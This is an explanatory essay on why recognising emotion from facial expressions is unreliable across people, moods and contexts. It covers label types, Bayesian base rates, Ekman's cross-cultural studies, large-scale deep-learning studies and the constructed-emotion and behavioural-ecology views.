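# Why emotion recognition from expressions is unreliable across people, moods and contexts, and what personalisation can fix

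## What an emotion recogniser measures and what it infers

Emotion recognition software estimates what a person feels from something a device can record, such as facial movements, the sound of a voice or a pulse. It is part of a branch of computer science called affective computing. In 2020 a Canon subsidiary in Beijing set its office doors to open when someone smiled, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). Some employers use the technology on job applicants. Scientific American's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, an opinion essay by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, warns that a candidate can lose out on a job because of a system watching the interview.

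The door only has to detect a smile, whether the visitor is happy, polite or just trying to get in. The interview system has to use the smile to judge something about the person. A camera can measure a smile, but the feeling has to be inferred, and researchers disagree about how far to trust that inference. Some hold that expressions mean much the same thing for everyone, others that the meaning depends on the person and the situation. Some engineers want to fit the software to each user, while some critics want no one to make the inference at all when a decision about a person depends on it.

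### Emotion, mood, affect and expression

Affect is the general word for feeling. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, use it to cover emotion, mood and sentiment, and note that researchers have not yet agreed on a definition of emotion. As a working distinction, an emotion is a short episode, usually about something in particular, such as anger at a colleague's remark. A mood is more diffuse and lasts for hours or weeks. It need not be about anything, so a person can be irritable from Monday to Friday without knowing why. The two are connected, since an irritable week probably contains more angry moments than a cheerful one.

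In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett (2022) treats "anger" as the name of a category with many instances. Each instance has physical features (facial movements, changes in the heart and sweat glands) and mental features (how unpleasant it feels, what the person wants, how they see the situation). Anger at a referee and anger at a letter from the bank may share some of these features and differ in others.

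An expression is a facial, vocal or bodily signal that other people or a device can observe. The usual phrase "an expression of anger" includes a conclusion about the feeling behind the signal. Naming the movement itself, such as a scowl, is safer because people also scowl when they squint at small print or have indigestion.

### From signal to score

Most emotion recognisers go through the same stages, though their details differ a good deal. A camera-based recogniser first finds the face in each frame of video and crops away the rest. It then turns the pixels into features, a much smaller set of numbers describing what the face is doing.

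The best-known features are action units, the visible movements listed in the Facial Action Coding System. Each corresponds to one facial muscle or a small group of muscles. Action unit 4 lowers the brows, 6 raises the cheeks and 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Many researchers associate happiness with a smile that combines 6 and 12. They associate anger with a scowl that combines 4, raised upper eyelids (5), tightened eyelids (7) and tightened lips (23). The coding system describes these movements but doesn't define what they mean.

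People can do the coding by eye after weeks of training, but they work frame by frame and very slowly. Software is faster. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reported in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that the programs of that time matched expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, front-facing, posed faces. In a 2017 competition on less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83%. Developers now have ready-made tools for similar jobs. Janssens and colleagues at Ghent University used Google's MediaPipe, which can locate 468 points on a face or describe it by 52 numbers that drive a three-dimensional head model.

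With a microphone, a recogniser measures features such as pitch, loudness, speaking rate and pause length. With a skin sensor, it may measure heart rate, breathing or skin conductance, which rises with sweating. *This sticker reads emotions (even the ones you try to hide)* (DeGeurin, 2025) describes a stretchy patch from Penn State University, about the size of a Band-Aid, that predicts the wearer's feelings from tiny physical changes. Some systems combine several channels.

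A recording also has to be shortened before use, because a face does very little for most of a conversation. In one method, the Ghent team added the 52 numbers into a single signal and kept the moments when it jumped above its recent level. The method found 24 of the 49 important moments that the researchers had marked by hand in 20 video fragments, so about half were lost before any model tried to interpret them.

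In the last stage, a model turns the features into an output. To train it, developers collect examples, label them, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The output usually takes one of two forms.

Many recognisers give a score to each emotion on a fixed list. Northeastern Global News reports that in 2005 one program rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. The scores add up to 100 because this kind of classifier typically divides a fixed total among the emotions its developers listed. An emotion missing from the list, such as boredom, gets no score, however well it fits the face. At best, 83% happy means that about 83% of the faces the program scored this way were labelled "happy", not that the sitter felt 83% of some maximum happiness. Even this interpretation holds only if someone has checked the scores against real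 outcomes.

Other recognisers place the person on continuous scales of valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). Contentment would be rated as pleasant and calm, while rage and panic would both be rated as unpleasant and highly activated. This avoids forcing every state into a named category, but it loses distinctions that matter to some users, since rage and panic call for rather different responses.

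An emotion recogniser measures features of the face, such as muscle movements, and then infers an emotion from them. Measurement errors can come from bad light, a hand over the mouth, or a tracker that mistakes a wrinkle for a frown, and a person can check for them by looking at the same frame. Even if the system measured every muscle movement perfectly, the inference from features to emotion would be just as uncertain.

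### What a label records

A model can only reproduce the kind of answer it was trained on, so what its output means depends on where the training labels came from. The label "anger" in a dataset can mean at least three different things.

A label may record what the person felt, which researchers usually learn by asking. Self-report is imperfect because people have to notice the feeling and find a word for it, and some have great difficulty doing either. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or neural measure that consistently distinguishes one emotion from the others across studies, so there is no independent way to check a self-report, and even the most careful label of what someone felt rests on somebody's judgement.

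A training label may record what observers perceived. Such labels are much cheaper to collect because the raters never have to meet the person on the screen. Barrett describes one project in which English speakers in India attached emotion words to 186,744 short YouTube clips. The researchers trained a network on those judgements and ran it on more than six million videos. Nobody could check the ratings or the network's outputs against what the people in the videos had been feeling.

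A label may also record what someone posed. In one study that Barrett and colleagues review, students in five countries heard a line such as "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it" and then made the face they thought they would make. The label was fixed before the students made the face, and the face shows their idea of how anger looks.

As a shortcut, experimenters often show people something frightening and record their emotion as "fear". This label is a guess at what they felt, and it is wrong for anyone who felt something else.

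Felt, perceived and posed labels agree in easy cases but can differ in ordinary life. When a shop assistant smiles at a rude customer, the felt label might be irritation and the perceived label happiness. If the manager had asked for a friendly face, the posed label would also be happiness. A model trained on perceived labels outputs "happy", which is correct against the perceived label but wrong against the felt one. Researchers tend to call both results "accuracy", but each measures agreement with a particular source of labels.

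In the Ghent study, for example, forty people each had six scripted conversations about recipes with a robot that deliberately made mistakes by interrupting, telling them too much or too little, or saying something irrelevant. After replying to each of the robot's utterances, participants pressed a button to show whether they had found it mistaken or out of place. This produced 2,600 video fragments, and participants had reported a mistake in 27.2% of them. Each label came from the participant's own experience, although strictly speaking it recorded a judgement about the robot and not an emotion.

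The team's models barely beat chance at predicting the button presses. To check whether the models were simply bad at reading faces, Janssens and colleagues also trained and tested them on 139 short clips from an online library, chosen because the people in them looked either clearly confused or neutral. The approach worked on those clips. The comparison is imperfect, because the clips lasted at most four seconds and nobody had to search for the important moment. But human raters who watched the robot conversations also caught only about half of the induced mistakes. The more likely explanation is that people often noticed the error without showing it. A model can't detect a reaction that doesn't appear on the face, and a test that uses only clips chosen for clear expressions won't reveal this problem.

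Janssens and colleagues cite an accuracy of up to 96.8% for models that sort face images into basic emotions. This figure measures how well a model reproduces the labels on those images. Finding out whether it can also recognise when a customer is annoyed would require testing it on customers who had reported being annoyed.

### Reliability, specificity and the base rate

Even if the labels record what people felt, we still need to know how much a scowl reveals about anger. Barrett and colleagues distinguish two properties that are easy to confuse.

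Reliability is how often the expression appears when the emotion is present. For scowling and anger, it is P(scowl | anger), the probability that a person scowls given that they are angry. Doctors call the same quantity the sensitivity of a test. Barrett and colleagues treat rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence for a link between an expression and an emotion, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

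Specificity is how often the expression is absent when the emotion is absent. If people scowl in 10% of the moments when they are not angry, the specificity of the scowl is 90%. Moments without anger include sadness and fear, but also confusion, concentration and stomach ache. A useful signal needs both reliability and specificity. If someone scowls all day, their scowl is perfectly reliable, but it can't show when they are angry because its specificity is zero.

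(Barrett and colleagues ask for two more things before anyone calls a movement an emotional expression. The pattern has to hold across different studies and populations, and there has to be good evidence that the people really were in the emotional state in question.)

Neither property is quite what the user of a recogniser wants, however. Reliability starts from the anger and asks about the scowl. The user has the scowl and wants to know about the anger, P(anger | scowl), which psychologists call a reverse inference. To turn the one into the other takes a third number, the base rate: how common anger is in that situation before anyone has looked at a face. Bayes' rule combines them:

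P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) ÷ [P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) + P(scowl | no anger) × P(no anger)]

The probability that a scowling person is angry is the share of all moments that contain an angry scowl, divided by the share that contain any scowl. Suppose people scowl in 35% of their angry moments and 10% of their other moments, and we count 2,000 moments in two different settings.

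| | Ordinary day (5% of moments angry) | Quarrel (50% of moments angry) |
|---|---|---|
| Angry moments | 100 | 1,000 |
| Scowls in those moments (35%) | 35 | 350 |
| Other moments | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| Scowls in those moments (10%) | 190 | 100 |
| All scowls | 225 | 450 |
| Probability that a scowl means anger | 35 ÷ 225 = 16% | 350 ÷ 450 = 78% |

A scowl has the same reliability and specificity in both columns. On an ordinary day, about five out of six scowls occur when the person is not angry, because people are angry much less often than not. In the quarrel, more than three out of four scowls occur when the person is angry. Even there, the absence of a scowl is weak evidence that someone isn't angry, since people are angry in 650 of the 1,550 moments without one, or 42%.

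The example also shows that overall accuracy can be a poor measure of how well a program detects anger. On the ordinary day, a program that outputs "angry" at every scowl and "not angry" otherwise is correct in 1,745 of the 2,000 moments, or 87%. A program that never outputs "angry" is correct in 95% of them.

The 35% is the only one of these inputs that comes from research. It is from Barrett's essay in Scientific American, which attributes it to meta-analyses, studies that pool earlier results. It applies to people in urban cultures and includes partial scowls. The source is probably, at least in part, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, in which Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies of six emotions and also ran an analysis that included partial expressions. Barrett had earlier given a lower figure, about 25%, in the Association for Psychological Science's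 *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. With 25% in the table, the two results become 12% and 71%, so the contrast between the settings holds with either figure. How often felt emotions show as predicted is itself disputed.

The 10% and both base rates are illustrative. Barrett and colleagues point out that most published studies do not report how often a facial movement occurs when the emotion is absent, so there is little choice but to assume a figure such as the 10%.

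### Three ways the numbers can change

A recogniser that treats everyone alike is in effect using one set of these numbers for all its users, all the time. The numbers can be wrong in three ways.

Barrett and colleagues note that facial muscles vary in size and arrangement and that some people lack certain muscles. People also differ in their habitual expressions. Suppose someone scowls whenever he reads, and so scowls in 35% of his calm moments as well as 35% of his angry ones. For him, a scowl carries no information about anger. If the probability that he was angry was 5% before he scowled, it is still 5% afterwards, and a system that raises it to 16% will consistently overestimate it.

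Situations also differ in how reliably a feeling shows on the face, not only in the base rate. The same woman may scowl freely when she is angry with her brother but hardly ever when she is angry with her boss. Who else is present, what has just been said and what the local culture permits can all change how often a feeling shows, and much of this is outside the camera's picture.

A person's expressions and emotions also change over time. Hunger, poor sleep or a low mood can make someone scowl more often without being angry, and an irritable fortnight can make them angry more often. Even carefully measured rates of scowling and anger from March may no longer fit the same person in June, a problem engineers call drift. Fitting a recogniser to an individual most directly addresses differences between people. It does not by itself provide information about the situation or account for later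 changes in that person.

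## The view that expressions mean much the same for everyone

If an expression means much the same whoever makes it, developers can train one recogniser on many people and apply it unchanged to everyone else. This position rests mainly on basic emotion theory. In *An argument for basic emotions*, Ekman (1992) uses "basic" to mean that emotions are separate states and evolved to prepare people for fundamental life tasks, such as escaping danger or coping with a loss. According to this theory, part of each emotion shows on the face, where other people can read it.

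In *The Universality of Emotion*, Irish (2025) traces the idea to Charles Darwin, who wrote in 1872 that "all the chief expressions exhibited by man are the same throughout the world". In a co-written reply to Barrett, the Berkeley psychologist Dacher Keltner points out that Darwin meant only the expressions he had studied, not every movement a face can make. Silvan Tomkins revived the theory in the 1960s, proposing nine universal emotions, each with an innate programme in the brain that sets off a typical pattern of bodily changes and facial movements.

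Few psychologists agreed with him. Ekman (1993), in *Facial Expression and Emotion*, recalls that when he started in 1965, the field saw the face as a poor source of mostly inaccurate and culture-specific information. Tomkins persuaded Ekman and another psychologist, Carroll Izard, to study the question across cultures, without telling either about the other. Both found that people in literate Western and Eastern countries largely agreed on which emotion word fitted a photographed face.

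### The Fore studies

These people might have learned the same expressions from the same films and magazines. To rule this out, Ekman worked with the Fore in the highlands of Papua New Guinea in 1967 and 1968. In an interview distributed by the publisher Macmillan, he says that most of the people he studied had met no more than one outsider before him, and that they had never seen a photograph, a film or a mirror.

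Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen published the first results in 1969. They showed people photographs of faces and asked which of six emotions each face expressed. In 1971, Ekman and Friesen reversed the task. Participants heard a short story, such as "His child has died, and he feels very sad", and picked the matching face from three photographs if they were adults or two if they were children. The fear story was much longer and described someone sitting alone in a house with no knife, axe or bow while a wild pig stands in the doorway.

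Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces the results. The table gives the percentage of people who chose the expected answer. The ranges in the last column depend on which other faces were offered.

| Emotion | US, 1969 | Fore, 1969 (Pidgin words) | Fore, 1969 (Fore words) | Fore adults, 1971 (story and three faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97 | 99 | 82 | 86–100 |
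| Anger | 69 | 56 | 50 | 82–87 |
| Sadness | 73 | 55 | 56 chose anger | 69–87 |
| Disgust | 82 | 29 | 44 | 77–89 |
| Surprise | 91 | 38 | 45 | 65–71 |
| Fear | 88 | 46 | 54 | 28–87 |

Guessing would give about 17% in the 1969 task and 33% in the 1971 one, so the Fore did much better than chance in most rows. Fear was the main exception. When one of the other two faces showed surprise, only 28% to 52% of adults picked the fearful one. The children scored between 76% and 100%, but their scores aren't directly comparable with the adults' because the children had only two faces to choose from and the fear story never offered a surprised face as the alternative.

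Ekman also ran the matching test in reverse, asking a Fore man to show how his face would look if friends had come, or if his child had just died, according to the Paul Ekman Group's *universal facial expressions*. Americans recognised such poses with high accuracy, according to a 2026 review, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*. In 1987 Ekman and colleagues repeated the word-choice task in ten cultures, including Estonia and Sumatra. A majority chose the expected word for every emotion in every culture, with rates from 60% (disgust in Japan) to 98% (happiness in Scotland).

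### Does a short list of answers inflate the agreement?

People who have to pick from a short list of emotion words can get the right answer by elimination. Lisa Feldman Barrett accepts that Westerners choose the expected word about 85% of the time in these tasks, but argues that the evidence no longer holds once researchers change the task slightly. Gendron and co-authors, who reviewed newer work in small-scale societies, think people sort faces using emotion concepts learned from their culture.

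The Fore results depended heavily on the task. Only 29% to 44% matched the disgusted face to disgust in 1969, but 77% to 89% did so when they had a story and three faces. One of the fear results looks like pure elimination. Adults choosing between fear, surprise and happiness picked the fearful face 48% of the time, about what they would score by ruling out the smile and guessing between the other two. Elimination doesn't explain every result, though. With anger and happiness as the alternatives, 87% matched the sad face to the sad story, well above the 50% expected from ruling out the smile and guessing.

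Ekman's reply to his critics is that Izard let people describe the faces in their own words and still found agreement across cultures for most emotions. He also wrote in 1993 that nobody had found a picture that at least 70% of one culture judged to show one of five emotions (fear, anger, disgust, sadness or enjoyment) and a similar share of another culture judged to show a different one. That standard is hard for critics to meet. For example, 56% of the people using Fore words called the sad face angry, which disagreed with the Americans' judgement but fell short of 70%.

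The early studies are therefore good evidence that people across cultures recognise some expressions at rates above chance, but they don't reliably establish what those rates are. They also relied almost entirely on posed faces and observers' judgements rather than on what anyone felt.

### Display rules

People behave differently at funerals in different countries. Basic emotion theory explains this with display rules, which Ekman defines as culture-specific prescriptions about who can show which emotions, to whom and when. Children learn these rules as they grow up. According to the theory, two widowers who feel the same grief start to make the same expression, but if one of them has learned that a man does not cry in front of guests, he suppresses it or covers it with a smile. Ekman thinks the hidden feeling sometimes shows in a brief or partial expression.

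For a recogniser, a rule that makes people hide a feeling lowers reliability, and a rule that requires a smile from someone who isn't happy lowers specificity. Both effects are compatible with the theory's claim that an unregulated scowl or smile means the same thing everywhere.

But theorists can use display rules to explain away almost any result. If the widower looks calm, they can say he is following a rule, and if he cries, they can say he is not. The explanation is testable only if it makes another prediction that researchers can check. For example, if people in one country only tone their expressions down, they should still show the same patterns of movement at a lower intensity. Researchers could not check this properly until they had much larger datasets.

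### More emotions and blurrier edges

In 1993 Ekman listed anger, fear, disgust, sadness and enjoyment as emotions with distinctive universal expressions, and thought the evidence for contempt, surprise and interest was far less certain. By then he no longer believed that each emotion had only one expression. He and Friesen had found 60 anger expressions, a group he called a family. The expressions share core features and vary with how intense the anger is, what provoked it and whether the person is trying to control it.

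*The expression of awe* (Keltner and Monroy, 2026) sets out the current version of the theory, which takes the family idea further and applies it to many more emotions. According to this version, brief patterns of behaviour accompany an episode of emotion, observers recognise them, cultures share them to some degree, and other social mammals behave similarly in comparable situations. The patterns now include gaze, posture, touch and the voice as well as the face.

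The qualifier "to some degree" is important. In one study that Keltner and Monroy describe, students in China, India, South Korea, Japan and the United States imagined 22 situations and expressed themselves freely. The researchers counted a movement as part of an emotion's core expression if at least half of the participants across the five cultures made it. For an imagined waterfall, which was meant to evoke awe, the core expression was raised eyebrows, a smile, an open mouth, a dropped jaw and a backward movement of the head. Students in India also puckered their lips. People in the five cultures shared 63% of the elements of the awe expression, and cultural differences accounted for another 14% of any one person's expression. Such signals are probabilistic, so raised eyebrows make it more likely that someone feels awe, but many people feel awe without raising them.

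Semantic space theory, which Keltner developed with the psychologist Alan Cowen, also has no boundaries between emotions. It describes an emotional state as a position in a space with many continuous dimensions, roughly one for each kind of feeling that people can reliably tell apart. Someone watching a thunderstorm might score high on awe and moderately on fear. On this view, six emotions are too few to describe what people feel, and so are the two scales of valence and arousal.

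To count the dimensions, researchers take two groups' average ratings of the same videos or faces, in tables X and Y with a row for each item and a column for each emotion word. They look for a set of weights α, of fixed length, that makes the two groups' weighted ratings rise and fall together as much as possible:

maximise Cov(Xα, Yα)

They then look for further sets of weights at right angles to those already found, and keep the ones that still work for participants they left out of the calculation. This should exclude a distinction that only one group makes, such as one between awe and surprise.

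### Six million videos

In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen and Keltner (2020) worked with researchers at Google to test whether people make the same faces in the same situations. The training labels came from English speakers in India, who chose from 28 categories. The team kept the 16 expressions that its network recognised best.

As Cowen and Prasad (2021) describe in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, the team then took three million public videos shot on mobile phones and used a second network to identify the situation in each, such as a wedding or a firework display. For each of 12 world regions, they calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each situation, then compared the regions. The second network might have relied partly on smiling faces to label a video as a wedding, so the team repeated the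 analysis on another three million videos, identifying the situations only from the accompanying text.

Each of the 16 expressions had its own associations, and these held around the world. Expressions that raters would label as awe occurred with fireworks, triumph with sport, and amusement with practical jokes. About 70% of the associations in each region were shared by all the regions, and neighbouring regions generally resembled each other more than distant ones did. The 70% measures how similar the regions are, not how accurately anyone could read a feeling from a face. Cowen told Scientific American, in *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, that his team was not claiming to infer feelings from facial movements.

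In the same article, Barrett objects that a network trained on people's judgements will absorb their beliefs. All the raters came from India, and they had to choose from a list of emotion words like "anger" instead of describing what they saw, such as a scowl. This is a stronger objection to the names given to the expressions than to the pattern of when they appeared. Whatever the raters believed about awe, the network applied the same standard everywhere, and faces that met it appeared with fireworks in every region. But the network could only find expressions that its raters had a word for. If people somewhere react to fireworks with an expression the raters wouldn't have recognised, the study would have missed it, so it probably overstates how similar people are.

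In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this problem. They showed 4,659 photographs of expressions to 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. Each participant copied a selection of the faces in front of a webcam and rated what they thought the person in the photograph was feeling, using 48 terms in one of four languages. Participants of all ages and appearances were randomly assigned faces to copy, so a network trained on the 423,193 copies had to rely on facial movement rather than the original person's looks or surroundings. The network also learned each country's ratings separately, without any information that the Spanish word for anger corresponds to the English one.

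The network found 28 dimensions of expression, of which 21 had much the same meaning in all six countries. Across all 28, the countries shared 63% of the meaning. The rest was a mixture of cultural difference, imperfect translation and sampling error. The face that people in three of the countries called awkward, for instance, suggested determination in Ethiopia and craving in Venezuela. Raters tended to agree that a face halfway along a dimension showed a moderate amount of the emotion or a blend. If emotions had sharp boundaries, such faces should have split the raters into two groups.

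This answers much of Barrett's objection about raters from a single culture, although the participants had to choose from a long list. But the ratings still record what observers perceived, and Brooks and colleagues say they did not try to establish which movements prove that someone feels an emotion.

### From faces to reported feelings

For that, researchers need to record the face and the feeling together. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos of things like births, accidents, pets and practical jokes. After each video, most participants chose from 34 emotions and rated how strongly they had felt them. The reports contained 21 dimensions of feeling that the English and Japanese answers had in common, and facial expressions predicted at least 12 of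 them. (Several of the researchers, including Cowen and Keltner, worked for Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-measuring software, and others worked for Google.)

The predictions worked better when they used more faces. A model using one American's face could predict how the average American felt about the video with a correlation of 0.26. In Japan the figure was 0.14. Averaging over many viewers raised the correlations to 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. These higher figures are estimates for a very large audience, and the Japanese one is based on only 61 people, who watched an average of 274 videos each.

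Averaging helps so much because of what the paper calls "massive individual differences". One American's recording captured 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average American's expression, and one Japanese recording just 3.1%. The share r² that an average of N recordings captures follows from the share r₁² for a single one:

r² ÷ (1 − r²) = N × r₁² ÷ (1 − r₁²)

With ten recordings, the American share rises to 63% and the Japanese share to 24%. Ten faces can therefore give a good deal of information about whether a clip is funny, even when a single face gives little.

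Expressions may still mean much the same for everyone despite the differences between individuals, because people react differently to the same clip, and someone who isn't amused has no reason to smile. When Cowen and colleagues applied a single model to everyone, about 70% of the variation in reported feeling that expressions could explain was specific to the individual, and the rest was shared with other viewers. This suggests the model was often detecting real differences in what people felt. But the 70% is a share of what the model explained. The team could not say how accurately a face predicts a person's feelings, because they did not know how consistently people had reported them.

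The study also tested the role of display rules. The predictions of a model trained on American faces had almost no correlation (0.01) with what Japanese viewers reported. The team then rescaled each facial measure within each country by subtracting the country's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a smile counted as big or small by local standards. The correlation rose to 0.67. For a model trained on Japanese faces and tested in the United States, rescaling raised the correlation only from 0.54 to 0.61. The patterns of movement were similar, but expressions of joy, amusement, disgust and romance were more than 60% stronger in North America and Europe than in Japan.

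This is probably the best single result in favour of the view. If the same movements had meant different things in the two countries, rescaling their intensity would not have fixed the model. But the study compared only two rich countries that watch many of the same films. Participants also sat alone at a computer and were told to use their faces expressively, after people in a pilot study said they had been holding back. A recogniser in a shop or an office has to read people who do hold back. Even under these favourable conditions, the model put sadness and anger, two important feelings, on the same dimension.

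### Voices and positive emotions

Some of the evidence from voices is at least as strong. Keltner and Monroy describe a study in which Cordaro and colleagues played vocal bursts (short wordless sounds such as groans and sighs) to people in Western Europe, East Asia and Southeast Asia. Listeners heard a one-line story, such as someone insulting you or you hitting your leg on a rock, and chose the matching sound from four. They picked the expected sound 79% of the time across 16 emotions, against 25% for guessing. The four sounds were either all pleasant or all unpleasant, so listeners couldn't succeed just by telling good feelings from bad ones, although people had made the sounds on request.

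Pleasant emotions are a harder case, because Ekman thought amusement, relief, pride and several others share one kind of smile. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) filmed 163 Dutch speakers describing times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Participants then picked the few seconds in which they thought they had shown the emotion most strongly. Software coded 25 facial actions in these clips, but its coding agreed with a human coder's well enough to be usable for only ten of them.

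Smiling was distinctive of eight emotions, including amusement and triumph, meaning that people smiled more for these than across the whole set. Nine others had different distinctive movements, such as a raised chin for determination. The remaining five had none: admiration, awe, being moved, feeling respected and *amae* (a Japanese word for the pleasure of depending on someone's indulgence).

Even the distinctive movements were weak clues. Raised cheeks appeared in 90% of the amusement clips and were 28% more likely there than in general, the largest difference in the study. People turned their heads in 96% of the interest clips, but that was only 6% more likely than in general, so a head turn is almost no evidence of interest. The differences would probably be larger if the comparison included unpleasant emotions.

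The missing awe expression is a problem for the theory because Keltner and Monroy describe one in the same journal issue. Manokara and colleagues suggest that the software may have missed the important movements, that the emotion may show elsewhere in the body, or that participants may have followed display rules because they knew they were being filmed. The first explanation doesn't fit awe very well, because raised eyebrows, smiling, parted lips and a dropped jaw were all among the ten usable actions. More likely, the results differ because the students at the imaginary waterfall were trying to express awe, while the Dutch participants were telling a story about it, and talking moves the mouth a lot. Whatever the reason, a recogniser trained on the students' expressions of awe would have had few cues to use in the Dutch recordings.

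### What the view predicts for a general-purpose recogniser

If Ekman's original version of this view is right, a recogniser trained on a few basic emotions should work nearly everywhere. Its mistakes should come mainly from people who hide or fake their expressions, and only rarely from a whole population using the expression for one emotion to show another.

The revised theory predicts that recognition will be harder. A recogniser would need to give graded scores on many dimensions and allow for blends of emotions. A developer who takes it to a new country would have to correct for how strongly people there express themselves, but after that correction it should keep most of its accuracy without learning new meanings for expressions.

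It should also work far better for groups than for individuals. A correlation of 0.70 means that the faces of a large American audience account for about half of the variation in how viewers feel on average. For a single viewer, the correlation is 0.26, so the face accounts for only about 7%. A film studio could reasonably use such a system to learn which scenes make audiences laugh, but this research gives very little support to an employer who uses it on a single job applicant.

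The view would be hard to defend if a recogniser still failed on a new population after researchers had corrected for intensity and checked its answers against what people there said they felt.

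## The view that meaning depends on the person and the situation

Since 2011, Barrett has used a photograph of Serena Williams taken just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. When only her face is shown, with her brows furrowed, eyes squeezed shut and mouth wide open, she looks terrified. Psychologists agree that the face looks different once people see the rest of the picture, but they disagree about why. Basic emotion theorists think some expressions have a meaning of their own, which the situation can adjust. Their critics think a facial movement has no fixed emotional meaning, and that people work out what it means from the movement and its context.

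Two theories support the critics. One is Barrett's theory of constructed emotion. The other is behavioural ecology, which the psychologist Alan Fridlund proposed and later developed with Carlos Crivelli. In both theories, expressions vary with the situation, but the theories differ on what an expression is.

### Constructed emotion

*Basic emotions or constructed emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2025) summarises Barrett's theory, in which the brain's main job is to keep the body's internal state in balance. The brain does this by combining sensations from inside the body with the surroundings and past experience, and preparing for what is likely to come next. If the past experience is of a kind the person has learned to call "anger", the person feels angry, and the same process prepares the heart, muscles and face.

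On this account, a person's facial movements depend on what they are about to do. Someone angry with a careless driver may shout, while someone angry with a landlord may smile because they need the lease. The smile is part of the second person's anger, just as the shout is part of the first's.

Ekman also accepts that anger has many expressions, but he thinks they share core features. Barrett thinks instances of anger need not share any feature. A researcher could still calculate an average angry face, but it might not match anyone's real face, just as no household contains the average 2.4 people. Barrett still considers each instance physically real, not an illusion. In her view, the word "anger" groups together instances that people in a culture have learned to treat as similar.

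In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) count as context where a person is, who else is there and what the person has just done, but also their goals, their past and the state of their metabolism. Someone who has slept badly or skipped lunch is therefore in a different context from the day before, even at the same desk with the same colleagues.

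### Expressions as social moves

Behavioural ecology puts less emphasis on feelings. The title of Crivelli and Fridlund's 2018 paper, *Facial displays are tools for social influence*, sums up the theory. In this view, a smile is an invitation to play or be friendly, a scowl is a warning to back off, and a sad face is a request for help. The person may feel happy, angry or sad, but the theory does not require it. It predicts that expressions will depend on who is watching and what the person wants from them.

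Fridlund tested this in 1991 by showing people a pleasant film. Some watched with a friend, some watched alone, and some watched alone but believed that a friend was watching the same film in another room. People smiled more when the situation was more social, even if the friend was not in the room, but they did not report feeling correspondingly happier. Hess, Banse and Kappas later varied both the film and the company, and found that each affected how much people smiled. Smiling therefore seems to depend on both feelings and audience.

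If someone smiles in an empty room, a behavioural ecologist can always suggest that they had somebody in mind. This is a problem for the theory because the suggestion is hard to refute, much like the basic emotion theorist's appeal to display rules.

The two theories imply different designs. If Fridlund and Crivelli are right, a system should predict what someone will do, such as leave the shop, or what they want from others, such as help from an assistant, and it should be trained on labels of that kind. If Barrett is right, a system can still reasonably estimate emotion, but it would need much more than the face, including some knowledge of the person.

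### What 155 actors did with their faces

In many studies of how people pose emotions, participants get only a short line about an insult or a bereavement, which encourages everyone to make the same stereotyped face. Le Mau and colleagues wanted richer situations, so they used 604 photographs of 155 professional actors from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who had given the actors detailed scenes to play. In one scene, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley.

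A group of 839 Americans read the scenes without seeing the photographs, about 30 scenes each, and rated how strongly each one evoked 13 emotions. Three trained coders recorded the facial movements in the photographs. To compare two faces, the researchers calculated a match score:

m = 2 × movements that both faces share ÷ (movements in the first face + movements in the second face)

If one actor makes three movements, another makes four, and two of the movements are the same, the score is 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. Identical faces score 1 and faces with no movements in common score 0.

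In the first analysis, a computer sorted the scenes into groups with similar emotion ratings, without using the 13 categories. The researchers tried every possible number of groups, from one to 604, and kept the grouping in which actors playing scenes from the same group had the most similar faces. This produced 80 groups with a typical match score of 0.4, and 34 of them scored at least that high. Basic emotion theory predicts that these groups would match the familiar emotions and the facial expressions usually linked to them. Only one did, and it resembled fear. Another resembled a mixture of fear and surprise. In a third, the actors tended to raise their cheeks, tighten their eyelids and pull up the corners of their lips, as in a standard happy smile, but raters had associated the scenes with happiness, interest, pride or surprise.

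The new groups are not very convincing replacements for the old categories. Ten of the 12 most consistent groups contained only two to four photographs, and searching 604 solutions for the best match tends to pick out small groups that look alike partly by luck.

The second analysis assigned each scene to its highest-rated emotion and compared the actor's face with the expression that basic emotion theorists predict. The typical match was below 0.4 for most emotions. It was 0.50 for happiness, 0.44 for both fear and surprise, and 0.63 for awe (based on only two photographs). All four count as moderate on the reliability scale that Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues use. That scale is strict for this comparison, because even two coders looking at the same photograph typically matched at only 0.71. For fear they matched at 0.57, so the actors' 0.44 is closer to the practical maximum than it seems.

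The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenes, and about half of all their scowls came from scenes about something else. The paper describes the second figure as moderate specificity, but it reflects the probability of anger given a scowl, which depends on how common anger was in the collection. Anger was the main emotion in 128 of the 604 scenes, so seeing a scowl raised its probability from 21% to about 50%. A scowl is therefore informative, but an employer who assumed it meant anger would be wrong about half the time.

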